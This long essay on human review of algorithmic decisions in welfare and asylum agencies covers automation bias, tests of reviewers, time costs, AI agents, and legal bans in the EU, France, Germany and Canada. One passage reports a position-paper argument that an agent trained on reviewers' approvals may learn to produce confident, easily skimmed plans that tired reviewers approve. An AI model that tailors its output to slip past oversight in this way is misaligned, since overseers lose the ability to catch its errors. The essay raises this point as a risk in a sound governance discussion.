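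An agency can also penalise disagreement without meaning to. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's software for assessing welfare eligibility, which leaves the final decision to a caseworker. They raise the possibility that caseworkers are short of time and have to justify any departure from the software's recommendation to quality staff. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written report, a tired caseworker will find reasons to agree. An agency could reduce this pressure by also asking caseworkers for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree.

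The EDPS adds that a system needing frequent intervention to work properly should not go into production. That is sensible, but it leaves reviewers with systems that rarely fail, which are the hardest to monitor attentively.

### Designing for distrust

One can also assume that some reviewers will be careless, biased or too close to their employer, and build the institution around that. Laux proposed this in an article published in 2024, drawing on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust by institutionalising *distrust*. Voters don't need to believe that a minister is honest if elections, courts and a free press can catch her out. As the EDPS summarises it, Laux's design has six principles:

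1. *Justification*: the organisation reports why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
2. *Periodic mandates*: people in supervisory roles serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow loyal to the supplier or the agency.
3. *Collective decisions*: several people or bodies share the supervision.
4. *Limited competence*: each body has a narrow remit, so that none controls everything.
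5. *Accountability in law*: people can challenge the oversight in court.
6. *Transparency*: the organisation discloses how the review works, whether it is more than symbolic, and how reviewers did in tests.

A welfare agency might avoid relying on people being especially virtuous by having one team review fraud flags, another re-examine a sample of the first team's work, and an outside auditor publish the results, with a different firm taking over the audit after three years.

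The design is weakest where everyone shares the same fault. The EDPS warns that it may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. In the European Commission's hiring experiment, recruiters saw themselves as serving their employer, and a panel of three such recruiters would presumably have served the employer too. Laux says his principles offer a scaffolding for trustworthy local arrangements but can't guarantee AI systems without risk.

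### Tests of the reviewer

Both approaches need some way of finding out whether review works. Agencies have several, and each detects something different.

**Planted errors** show what share of mistakes a reviewer catches. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A welfare agency could add 40 files with known faults to the queue over a month. If caseworkers catch 14, their detection rate is 35 per cent, give or take about 14 points. If they also wrongly reverse 3 per cent of correct outputs, their review reduces errors only when the software is wrong more than about 8 per cent of the time, by the formula in the section on experiments.

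Planting errors to test reviewers works even when nobody knows the right decision. A tester could delete an important sentence from the summary of an asylum interview and see whether the caseworker notices, without knowing whether the applicant is telling the truth. But planted errors only test for faults that somebody thought of, and the agency must remove the altered file before it affects anyone.

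**Recording a judgment before seeing the output** shows how much the software changes people's decisions. If a caseworker writes "pay" and changes it to "refuse" after seeing the score, the record keeps both answers, and an auditor can ask what changed her mind. The experiments suggest that people still give up correct answers this way, so the method may be more useful for measuring the software's influence than for reducing it. An agency could hide the score in one file in 20. The EDPS also recommends regularly testing staff without the system, which would show whether they are losing the ability to do the work unaided.

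In **random re-decision**, a second official decides a sample of cases afresh, without seeing the software's output or the first official's answer. This can show whether officials rarely override the software because they agree with it or because they defer to it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it 95 per cent of the time. If officers deciding blind reached the same rating as VioGén in 94 per cent of a sample, there would be little to worry about. If they did so in only 75 per cent, the software was probably influencing many of the original decisions, though someone would still have to work out whether for better or worse.

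The sample should include cases that no human has seen, such as the 1,900 job applicants whom software rejected before the recruiters started work. Deciding cases again measures agreement, so it is better at showing whether decisions are consistent than whether they are correct.

**Override records** can reveal patterns that no single file contains. Green recommends checking them for racial disparities. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the case is complicated. Either may mean that reviewers are paying less attention, although caseworkers also get faster as they learn. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such records are a form of workplace surveillance. The records also lose their value once they become targets, because staff who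 must override 5 per cent of cases will meet that quota, but not necessarily by overriding the right ones.

**Notice and appeal** bring in facts that no official has. Only the housing claimant knows that she never had a second job. Her appeal corrects her own case, but if 30 appeals in a month mention a namesake's tax record, they also reveal a fault in how the agency matches records, provided someone counts them. In the Dutch city, de Troya and colleagues found an official impact assessment which said that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". They suspect that staff handle complaints one at a time, in which case nobody would notice a pattern. Appeals also miss people who never learned about the software or who gave up.

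### A time budget

All of this takes time, and the agency usually bought the software to save time. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours (420 minutes) a day for files. Deciding a claim by hand takes her 42 minutes: 12 to collect records, 15 to read the file, 5 to decide and 10 to write the letter. She finishes 10 claims a day.

New software collects the records, recommends a result and drafts the letter, which removes 22 minutes of work. If the reviewer reads the file, makes the decision and trusts the software for the rest, she can finish 21 claims a day. But she will not notice that the tax record belongs to someone else with the claimant's name, because she never checks whose record it is.

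Proper review adds some work back. The reviewer needs four minutes to confirm that the records belong to the claimant, three to compare the recommendation with her own view, and five to correct the letter. Justifying overrides adds an average of three minutes per file if she overrides 15 per cent of cases and spends 20 minutes on each. Re-deciding 5 per cent of files blind, at 42 minutes each, adds about two minutes per file, and planting one error for every 50 real files adds less than one minute.

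| Way of working | Minutes per file | Files per day |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42 | 10 |
| With software, unchecked | 20 | 21 |
| With its work checked | 32 | 13 |
| And overrides justified | 35 | 12 |
| And re-decisions and planted errors | 38 | 11 |

The agency still gains one file a day, well short of the 11 it might have expected. Most of the time goes on the review itself, and little on testing the reviewer. If she had to override about 36 per cent of cases instead of 15, the agency would save no time. A second full review of every file would bring the total to about 70 minutes a file, far more than deciding by hand, and even a second review of one file in five would take more time than the software saves. The agency can therefore use Laux's collective decisions for only a small share of cases, unless it is willing to spend more time than it did before.

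An agency might accept that, if people and software together made better decisions. But one that has already promised the full saving to its finance ministry will set a target near 21 files a day, which caseworkers can meet only by skipping the checks. Anyone assessing a proposal for human review could start by asking for this calculation.

### When checking means redoing the work

The budget assumed that the caseworker still reads the file herself. General-purpose AI models, which people can direct in ordinary language to do almost any task with text, can do much of that reading for her. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing that is not yet peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that this undermines human review altogether.

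With a narrow tool, they say, the officer and the software do different jobs. The tool supplies a score with a known error rate. The officer adds what she knows about the situation and decides whether the score makes sense, and she doesn't need to check how the tool works. When a general-purpose model writes an analysis of the evidence, it does the officer's own job. To find an error in the analysis, she must already know the right analysis or produce it herself, so reviewing it properly saves her no work.

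The asylum summaries raised the same problem. Suppose the full file takes a caseworker 15 minutes to read and the summary takes five. If she reads both to check the summary for omissions, she spends 20 minutes, five more than she would have without the summary.

Relins and Birks also doubt that agencies can avoid the problem by limiting such tools to low-stakes work. Summarizing an incident report may seem like routine administration, but a supervisor might rely on the summary to decide whether a child is at risk.

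AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, also give reviewers more to approve. An agent handling a housing claim might take 30 steps to search four databases, email the landlord, recalculate the rent and update the file. If the caseworker spends 20 seconds approving each step, that takes 10 minutes, and by the twentieth step she may be approving without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". Faas and colleagues cite Baum and Laux's argument that a person who routinely approves every output is only a gate in the process and provides no oversight.

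Mitchell and colleagues think the damage also builds up over time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A caseworker who no longer collects records herself forgets what a suspicious one looks like. If developers then train the agent on her approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans, because those are what a tired reviewer approves. This is plausible, but they argue it in a position paper. Much of the evidence they cite on agents comes from software developers, and nobody has yet followed welfare officials doing this work for several years.

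### Smaller tasks and samples

Reviewers can often check a model's work without redoing it. A model might take a minute to find the clause that sets the rent in a 40-page lease, where a caseworker would need 20. Once she has the page number, she can confirm the figure in seconds. The claim that checking means redoing the work is much stronger for summaries and assessments, where the worst errors are omissions, which a reviewer can't find by turning to a cited page.

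So an agency can keep review feasible by giving software tasks whose results a person can check quickly. Relins and Birks recommend a narrow tool wherever one would do. They would not count a general-purpose model packaged for a single task, because it would still have the general model's weaknesses. Their objection seems right for summaries but perhaps too strict for the lease. The agency could test the model on 1,000 leases with known rents, as it would test any other tool, and the caseworker can check the figure whichever tool produced it. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

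The equivalent for agents is to limit what they may do alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a whole unit of work before a person reviews it, and requiring approval only for steps that need judgment. The housing agent could search databases freely but would need approval to stop a payment. The caseworker would then make one real decision instead of 30 nominal ones.

When a system produces summaries, the agency can check a sample of them. Comparing one summary in ten with the full file adds an average of 1.5 minutes per file across all files, which leaves 8.5 of the 10 minutes saved. But, as with the Home Office's checks, most of the bad summaries would still reach caseworkers. If 5 per cent of 10,000 summaries contain a serious omission, about 450 of those 500 would get through. The EDPS adds that sampling may find harm only after it has happened, and suggests checking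 more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Reviewing only a sample doesn't prevent boredom either. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors who had to review only five conversations a week and still found the work repetitive. The tutors found it more stimulating once a filter let them choose which conversations to concentrate on, but a reviewer who picks her own cases no longer has a random sample.

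The agency could also require a full reading only before a refusal. If caseworkers refuse half of all claims, this adds an average of 7.5 minutes per file and leaves 2.5 of the 10 minutes saved. Some people would receive money they weren't entitled to because a summary omitted a fact that counted against them, but an official would read the whole file before any claimant lost her rent money. However, the official would have read the summary first and might already have made up her mind.

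## Whether the law should close some decisions to machines

An agency that requires its officials to read the whole file before every refusal can drop that requirement as soon as its backlog grows. A legislature can prevent this with a fixed boundary, a legal rule that forbids delegating a class of decisions to machines, whatever the safeguards or benefits in a particular case. The EU, France, Germany and Canada all have rules of roughly this kind, though most forbid less than one might expect.

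### What the existing rules forbid

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some uses of AI outright. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Two of the bans are especially relevant to decisions about people.

The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A housing office would plausibly break this rule by marking a claimant down for quarrelling on social media, but not by marking her down for undeclared wages. Under European Commission guidelines, the ban applies to both public and private bodies.

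The other ban, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, forbids using AI to predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. "Solely" refers here to the evidence, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it means that no human was involved. A banned prediction therefore remains unlawful even if a police officer reads the score before acting on it. But the ban exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Benefit fraud is a crime in many countries, so the ban might cover a fraud model that used only age, address and family size, but probably not one that started from a mismatch in someone's tax records.

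Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not ban software from refusing asylum, a benefit or a loan. The Act allows lie detectors to be used on migrants, but classes them as high-risk systems that need safeguards. The July 2026 amendments added bans only on AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material.

Since 1978, France has barred courts from basing judgments even partly on an automated personality profile. The rule is now in Article 47 of its data protection law. A French judge therefore probably could not cite a score like COMPAS, even as one factor among several. Judges may still use software to search case law, because the search does not evaluate anyone's personality.

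French agencies have more freedom. A 2018 law let them fully automate individual decisions, and the Constitutional Council upheld it that June in decision 2018-765 DC, on several conditions. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision, and be able to explain in detail how it worked in that person's case. A human must decide any administrative appeal. The software may not use sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions. An agency also may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

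That last condition rules out a fraud model that adjusts itself every night. A model that developers train once, test and freeze could meet it, if the agency can explain the model to a claimant. The condition on sensitive data may matter more for asylum, since nearly every asylum file contains something about religion, politics or ethnic origin. French law therefore seems to rule out fully automated asylum decisions, although it doesn't mention asylum.

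In Germany, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum* (section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to waive a penalty. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is leeway in judging whether a vague condition is met. Courts largely defer to the official on such judgments, as they do to an examiner who grades an oral exam.

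The German parliament amended other parts of the act in July 2026 but left section 35a unchanged (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, 2026). Another bill may follow, since a federal government progress report sets a target of bringing one to cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026).

Section 35a covers fewer decisions than its fame suggests, because tax and social security law have their own rules, as the legal scholar Annette Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*. These rules allow full automation unless something in the case gives an official reason to handle it. A German pension agency can therefore choose to automate a decision fully unless something about the case looks unusual. Section 35a is also an ordinary statute, which parliament could override with a later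 one.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels by impact. The effects of a Level I decision are usually reversible and brief, while those of a Level IV decision are usually irreversible and perpetual. In the 2024 text, software may decide alone at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a human must make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, to operate.

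Departments set the level with a questionnaire that has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The official responsible for the programme must complete it, so the people who want the system help decide how strict the rules for it will be. Departments must publish the result, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

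A clerk who approves 300 refusals a day could satisfy a requirement that a human make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments document complaints and human overrides and use them to find faults. If someone reads these records, they would make it easier to detect reviewers who approve decisions without examining them.

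### Reasons for a fixed rule

One argument for a fixed rule is that nobody should trade dignity for savings. At the opening of his encyclical, before he turns to particular uses of AI, Leo XIV uses the Tower of Babel as an image of projects that sacrifice "human dignity for efficiency". The strict version of the argument is that no saving could justify so serious a wrong, but this is hard to establish with the arguments from dignity.

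A more modest version doesn't need that claim. Suppose software that refuses asylum claims would save a ministry four million euros a year. Nobody can put a comparable figure on what it means to an applicant that no one listened to his account. If officials weigh the two afresh for each new system, they will tend to favor the savings because those can be measured, even when they sincerely care about applicants being heard. A legislature that suspects this of its own future officials can settle the matter in advance by barring such systems.

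Workload is another reason. An agency usually stops reviewing cases properly by gradually raising its targets rather than by deciding to. It might go from 11 files a day to 12, then to 13 during a backlog, and stay at 13 after the backlog has gone. A duty of "meaningful" review doesn't set a number of files above which the agency breaks the law. The EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight procedures where the risk is high and lighter ones where it is low. This is sensible advice for a careful agency, but it gives an overworked one a reason to classify its system as low-risk.

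A clear rule should also be easier to enforce, just as a speed limit is easier to enforce than a duty to drive reasonably. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a precise rule takes more work to draft but less to apply, so it is worth drafting when the same situation comes up often. Asylum and benefit claims fit that description, since they come up tens of thousands of times a year.

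A fixed rule against a tool is much easier to enforce than a fixed rule about who decides. An inspector can establish in a day whether a ministry has installed a tool for scoring the credibility of asylum seekers. If the rule instead requires a human to make the final decision, the inspector has to work out what the caseworker was thinking, which is also why "meaningful involvement" is so difficult to police. Even with a rule against a tool, the deployer has to recognise that the rule applies. The British regulator's findings on recruitment, as Chambers summarises them, suggest that many employers automate decisions without realising it.

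### Harmless uses and long queues

Any rule simple enough to enforce will sometimes forbid things it shouldn't. If a human had to make every decision about a state benefit, someone would have to approve each pensioner's yearly increase. At ten seconds each, ten million pensions would take about 28,000 hours, a year's work for 17 full-time officials. The same rule would also let a caseworker refuse an honest family because her screen showed only a fraud score of 85.

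Waiting also harms applicants. An asylum office that decides 1,000 claims a month and has 12,000 waiting would take a year to clear them, even if no new claims arrived. If software could grant 4,000 of those claims at once, because the applicants' nationality and documents leave little doubt, officials would finish the other 8,000 in eight months. Even the people whose claims need a human would wait less. If 2 per cent of the automatic grants were mistaken, 80 people would receive protection they weren't entitled to. A strict ban would prevent those 80 mistakes, but thousands of people would wait months longer for a decision.

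A ban on automated decisions need not cause delay if the office finds a quicker way to use its staff. In February 2023 the Home Office began sending questionnaires to many asylum seekers from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Libya, Syria and Yemen, so that officials could grant clear claims without a full interview. This saved time by asking fewer questions, and a person still decided each claim. Anyone who blames a ban for delay should first show that the office has tried this approach.

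### The judge down the corridor

The case for banning automated asylum decisions rests on the assumption that people will decide the claims reasonably well. The best-known evidence against that assumption is *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag of American asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by immigration judges between 2000 and 2004. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Nationally, female judges granted asylum in about 54 per cent of cases and male judges in 37 per cent. Applicants with a lawyer won 46 per cent of the time, and those without one 16 per cent.

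Nobody knows which of the Miami judges was closer to the truth, but we can estimate the minimum number of mistakes they made between them. Suppose each heard 500 claims (an invented number), with the same number of good claims in each set. The strict judge would have granted 25 and the lenient one 440. If 250 claims in each set were good, the strict judge wrongly refused at least 225 people and the lenient one wrongly accepted at least 190, so at least 415 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong. The total can't fall below 415 whatever the true number of good claims, because the lenient judge granted 415 more claims than the strict one, and each of those extra grants reflects a mistake by one judge or the other.

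This calculation assumes that every claim has a right answer and that the judges received similar cases. The second assumption is only roughly true, since some judges hear more applicants in detention, who find it harder to get a lawyer. The data are also more than 20 years old. But differences between cases are unlikely to account for a gap of 83 points, which makes a right to a human decision look less valuable to the man assigned to the strict judge.

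Software would not necessarily do better. A program that refused everyone would be perfectly consistent, but if half the claims were good it would get 500 of the 1,000 wrong, more than the judges' minimum of 415. A model trained on the two judges' decisions would learn from at least 415 mistakes, none of them marked as mistakes. Software might also repeat one mistake for every applicant, whereas a strict judge harms only those whose cases she hears. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues wanted better hiring, training and resources for judges. A court could also use statistics to find the judges whose results differ most from their colleagues', without having a machine decide anything about an applicant.

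### Five places to draw the line

If some decisions need a human, the law has to specify which. The criterion could be how much discretion the decision involves, how severe its effects are, whether they are reversible, how vulnerable the affected person is, or whether the decision is in their favor. The table applies each criterion strictly. "Open" means software may decide alone, and "closed" means a human must decide.

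| Line | Yearly pension increase | Benefit refusal after a fraud flag | Asylum refusal | Asylum grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Open | Open for the facts, closed for the penalty | Disputed | Disputed |
| Severity | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Irreversibility | Open | Depends on the speed of appeals | Closed | Probably open |
| Vulnerability | Closed for many | Often closed | Closed | Closed |
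| Direction | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |

A test based on **discretion** gives the obvious answer for pensions and a surprising one for asylum. In German law, an official must recognise an applicant as a refugee if he meets the conditions, and on the usual view the courts can fully review the official's assessment. The decision therefore involves neither kind of leeway in section 35a. Software still cannot make it, because no statute permits automation and the applicant has a right to an interview. A layperson would say that deciding whether to believe a torture survivor takes a great deal of judgment, and a law that used "discretion" in this everyday sense would close the decision to machines.

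The larger weakness is that a government can remove discretion by writing a cruder rule. The Dutch all-or-nothing approach to childcare benefits and the South African rule that treated every deposit as income both left officials almost nothing to weigh. This line would have allowed machines to apply both because they were so rigid.

**Severity** is the natural test if the concern is what happens to people, and Canada's levels partly rest on it. A fraud refusal that costs a family its rent money would be closed to machines, even if the underlying question is a simple matter of fact. But losing 200 euros a month is an annoyance to one pensioner and a disaster to another, so the law would need either a fixed amount, which is arbitrary, or an inquiry into each person's finances. A severity test can also miss small mistakes made in large numbers. If a program underpays ten million pensioners by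 three euros a month, no single decision is severe, but the government withholds 360 million euros a year that it owes them.

The **irreversibility** line rests on the idea that a later review is enough if it can still correct the mistake. If so, a human needs to be involved before a decision takes effect only where a mistake would do lasting harm. This fits asylum well, since an appeal is of little use to someone the state has already sent back to his torturers.

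Whether a benefits refusal can be fully reversed depends on timing. A court can order an agency to repay missed housing support, but it can't return a flat to a tenant evicted in the meantime. If a landlord can evict after two months of arrears and an appeal takes five, a successful appeal may come too late to save the tenant's home. An agency could solve this for people already on benefits by continuing to pay until a human has reviewed the refusal. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so she would need a provisional one or a human decision at the start.

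**Vulnerability** is the only criterion that depends on the person rather than the type of decision. It reflects a fair worry, because someone who is ill, very young or unable to speak the language is less likely to notice a mistake and contest it. But applied strictly, it would bar machines from deciding the pension increase for many pensioners, who would gain nothing from having an official check the arithmetic. The agency would also have to find out who is vulnerable by collecting sensitive data that some people would rather keep private.

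A law that reserved decisions about children for humans would do little for a boy of 16 if a program had already classed him as 19. This could happen in Britain, where the government announced in July 2025 that it would use facial age estimation for asylum seekers who claim to be under 18 and whose age is unknown or in dispute. Researchers from Responsible AI UK, a university network, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that trauma, violence and malnutrition can age children prematurely, so the software may mistake them for adults. The hardships that make these children vulnerable would then also contribute to the mistake. The researchers urged caution but did not ask for a ban.

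A line drawn by **direction** lets a machine grant a request but not refuse it. Norway's residence permits and the EU's travel authorisations work this way. European asylum procedure has a similar asymmetry without software, since officials must normally interview applicants but can skip the interview if the evidence is enough to recognise them as refugees. At the higher levels, Canada requires a fuller explanation when a decision denies someone a benefit or service. German law goes further for some permits. If a statute provides for it, an application counts as approved when the authority misses the deadline for deciding, normally three months. Nobody decides in that case, and it would be odd to say that the applicant's dignity has suffered.

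The main attraction of letting software grant claims but leaving refusals to officials is that the state bears most of the mistakes, and it can absorb them more easily than a refused family can. The rule is hard to apply to anything scarce, though. If 200 families apply for 20 flats, software that grants 20 applications has in effect refused the other 180. Partial awards are also awkward, since a payment of 300 euros to someone entitled to 450 is both a grant and a refusal. And if software grants the easy claims in a minute while the rest wait 14 months for an official, the delay can harm those still waiting in some of the ways a refusal would.

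People may also abuse automatic grants once they learn which answers produce them. An agency can check a random sample afterwards, but if it demands the money back from people who made honest mistakes, it repeats part of the Dutch affair.

The lines differ most on a clear asylum grant. The severity and vulnerability lines would both bar machines from making it, because the decision is life-changing and the applicant is at risk, though he would presumably welcome a quick grant. That counts against using either line alone. The lines also differ on the fraud refusal, where the discretion line would let software decide an honest claimant's case just because her income is a matter of fact.

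For these three cases, a rule that combines direction and irreversibility seems the most defensible. Software could grant claims freely, but could refuse one only if a human could correct the refusal before it did lasting harm. Pensions would rise automatically, people already receiving housing support would keep it until someone had read their file, and no program could refuse an asylum seeker. This rule would cost more in wrongful payments than one based on discretion, and it would not restrict the fraud flag, because the flag itself doesn't refuse anyone.

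### The campaign against AI in immigration decisions

Open Rights Group calls its British campaign "Ban AI in immigration decisions", but the recommendations in its October 2026 report are milder. It wants the Home Office to suspend the summary and policy search tools and help the applicants already affected. It also wants an independent evaluation of the tools in live use, with published results, and an inspection by the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. It demands that nobody use AI in asylum decisions without proper consultation, compliance with domestic and international law, and respect for human rights principles.

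That last demand sets a standard rather than a permanent ban, since a tool that met all the conditions could return. Perhaps the organisation chose it because a minister can agree to a suspension without admitting that the tools were a mistake. High error rates support a suspension, but a permanent ban needs a reason to object even to accurate summaries.

The case for suspension rests partly on secrecy. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office has not published the summary tool's prompts or entered the tools in the government's register of algorithms, has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form, and has no plans for an independent audit. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the faults found so far are typical. A suspension would give the department a reason to be more open, though one could argue that the secrecy justifies only a demand for openness.

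The government holds that there is nothing to ban, because caseworkers make the decisions. Ministers have not promised a suspension, and the planned age checks suggest they want more AI in the asylum system.

Taken on its own terms, the government's answer is a good argument against a narrow ban. British law already restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, and asylum claims nearly always contain such data. A new law that only barred machines from refusing asylum would not affect the Home Office's existing tools, so campaigners who object to those tools have to argue for a ban on decision support.

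### Whether a ban must cover scores and summaries

If a ban applies only when no human is involved, an agency can escape it by involving a person. Lawmakers have addressed this in two ways. Canada's directive covers systems that only support a decision, even where "an officer makes the final decision", according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It requires testing and notice for scores and summaries but does not forbid them. The French rule for courts and the EU's ban on crime prediction forbid certain kinds of evidence, whoever signs the decision.

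Forbidding all fraud scores could lead agencies to investigate more honest people for each false claim they find. In the example used throughout, 20 of 1,000 housing claims are false, and the model flags 65 claims, 16 of them correctly. If the agency had to pick 65 claims at random, it would find one or two false ones and investigate about 64 honest people. That is almost 50 honest people for each false claim, compared with about three under the model. Officials who picked cases by instinct might do better than chance, but they might also single out people with foreign names.

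It seems better to let a score open an inquiry but never count as evidence. The investigator would see the flag and ask for payslips. A second official, who didn't know about the flag, would decide on the payslips alone. She might guess that every file she received had been flagged, so the agency would have to mix in unflagged ones. If it chose those at random and examined them just as closely, it could also learn whether flagged files contained more fraud or had only attracted more scrutiny, which nobody could tell from the British visa tool.

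A credibility score for asylum seekers is much easier to rule out. There is so little independent proof of who told the truth that developers could not show that a ban would make decisions less accurate. The score would still impress a tired caseworker, and an applicant could hardly rebut it. AI lie detectors have the same defect, so it is strange that European law permits them at the border.

Whether to ban summaries is harder to decide. The British pilot saved 23 minutes on each transcript. A ministry with 10,000 interviews a year would save about 3,800 hours, the work of a little over two full-time caseworkers. Even if a ban prevented only a handful of wrongful refusals a year, many people would think it worth two salaries. The case for a ban is weaker if better tools save several hours per case, or if the time saved does shorten the queue.

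Drafting such a ban is harder than justifying it. Open Rights Group objects that both British tools generate new text instead of retrieving existing text, and a rule could be based on that distinction. An official could use software that finds every mention of "May" in a transcript, because she would then read the applicant's own words, but she could not use a paragraph that a model had written about him. The rule would also cover the policy search tool, which a ban limited to personal data would miss because its answers are about countries. But machine translation generates new text too, and a strict rule would leave an official unable to read an Arabic arrest warrant until a translator was free. The law would need an exception for translation, even though a mistranslation can ruin a claim as thoroughly as an omission can.

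A narrower rule would forbid summaries only in refusals. A caseworker who has read the summary may have made up her mind, so the office would need to give the transcript to a different caseworker whenever the first one wanted to refuse. The case system could block the second caseworker from opening the summary, which would be easy to audit.

Lawmakers considering a ban on official tools also have to account for unofficial ones. A caseworker with a target of ten decisions a week can paste a 50-page transcript into a chatbot on her own phone and ask for a summary. The ministry would then have no record of the summary, no test of its accuracy and no control over where a refugee's testimony had gone.
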